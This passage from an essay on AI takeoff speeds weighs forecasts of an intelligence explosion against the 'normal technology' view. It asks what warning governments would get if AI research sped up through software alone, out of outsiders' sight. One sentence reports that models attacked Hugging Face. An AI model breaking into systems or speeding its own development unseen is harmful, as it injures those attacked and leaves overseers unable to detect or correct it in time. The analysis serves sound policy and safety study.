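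In his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil says he differs from Christiano mainly over whether software alone can sustain the loop. In Patel's transcript, Erdil describes developers who have a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, which better AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use. For an explosion, the gains must continue through many orders of magnitude before they run out, so that something like ten years of progress fits into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports more. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear soon afterwards.

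Several economists and writers share Erdil's doubts. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Smith also lists arguments that Ramez Naam made in September. METR's findings in November contradicted Naam's claim that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but OpenAI's data still support his claim that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process.

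Ideas can get harder to find at any value of r, so the growing difficulty doesn't show whether the loop will speed up. It still will if the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Estimates of r also come from a period when people did nearly all of the research. An AI workforce might have fewer original ideas than people do but test far more ideas, and nobody has data on how quickly returns diminish for such a workforce. Even a 10 to 20% chance within three years is high by the standards that governments apply to other disasters.

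### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect gradual change. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will affect society much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

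Suppose a new method takes two years to invent and one to turn into a product, which then takes ten years to spread through hospitals. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the whole process takes 11.2 years instead of 13, because hospitals still have to test the product, train their staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. A sudden advance in the laboratory would therefore reach most patients gradually, and health ministries would have years to adjust.

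For jobs, schools and medicine, this is probably the best reason to expect time to respond, even after a sudden breakthrough. It protects much less against dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. The loop requires only one adopter, the company that built the model, and that company can start using the model the day training ends. A break-in requires only one model with an internet connection, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had no customers.

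Slow adoption also takes away evidence that AI research is speeding up, because employment, output and AI companies' sales will look fairly ordinary in the meantime. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor could take the slowdown as a sign that AI is behaving like other technologies, but somebody worried about AI speeding up AI research would expect the same figures, because a company can speed up its research without selling anything more.

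The two sides also recommend different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Better hospital backups, tested software and honest reporting by AI companies are useful whichever side is right. The policies conflict when resilience takes ten years to build and the danger may be one or two years away.

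### What outsiders would see first

Smith says he has become increasingly sceptical that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. Warning time is one reason to agree. In the earlier example, the law, which took 18 months, came two months late even with steady doubling every four months. A legislature that slow has a problem whether r is above or below 1. The explosion matters more once a government has missed its first chance to act. When r is 2, the four doublings after danger begins take less than four months, so the government has almost no time for a second attempt. If doubling continues steadily every four months, it has another sixteen months.

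Whether outsiders get any other warning depends on what AI must automate for the loop to run. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) contrasts two views. In the fast view, automating AI research is enough, and physical technology hardly changes until AI is already vastly superhuman. In the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, from chip factories to the machines that equip them, so the loop takes longer to get going and people see physical changes before AI can do all of a scientist's work.

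Factories are difficult to hide because building one means ordering machines, connecting power and obtaining permits, so suppliers, neighbours and tax authorities find out. If AI progress depended on new factories, a government could count robots and chip plants and have years to act. But AI can also speed up AI research through software alone, in data centres that already exist. Satellite photographs of them would look the same, and their electricity bills might too, because chips use about as much power running AI researchers as serving customers.

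Outsiders might still notice indirect signs. A company that moved chips from its customers to its own research might raise prices, limit use or postpone a release. But companies also do these things for ordinary commercial reasons and, by late 2026, for safety reasons. Extraordinary results in mathematics would be a better sign, but they wouldn't show how much of the company's research is done by AI. The most direct evidence is inside the company: the share of chips used for research, the tasks that people still do, and how quickly each new model improves on the last.

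Release delays shorten the warning further in the software case. In the loop where r is 2, AI inside the company goes from 8-hour tasks, which set off the alarm, to 128-hour tasks, where danger begins, in 15.4 months. If public models lag nine months behind, officials who watch only those models have 6.4 months left when they see the alarm. When danger begins, the best public model completes tasks of about 17 hours, roughly one doubling past the alarm. An analyst with only that evidence could reasonably report that AI was improving at its usual pace.

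Robots are among the more visible developments to watch for in 2027. Erdil expects that within a year AI will control robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. If the loop needs physical industry, such robots would be an early sign, with much of the takeoff still ahead. If software alone is enough, the most important research could be over before these robots are common.
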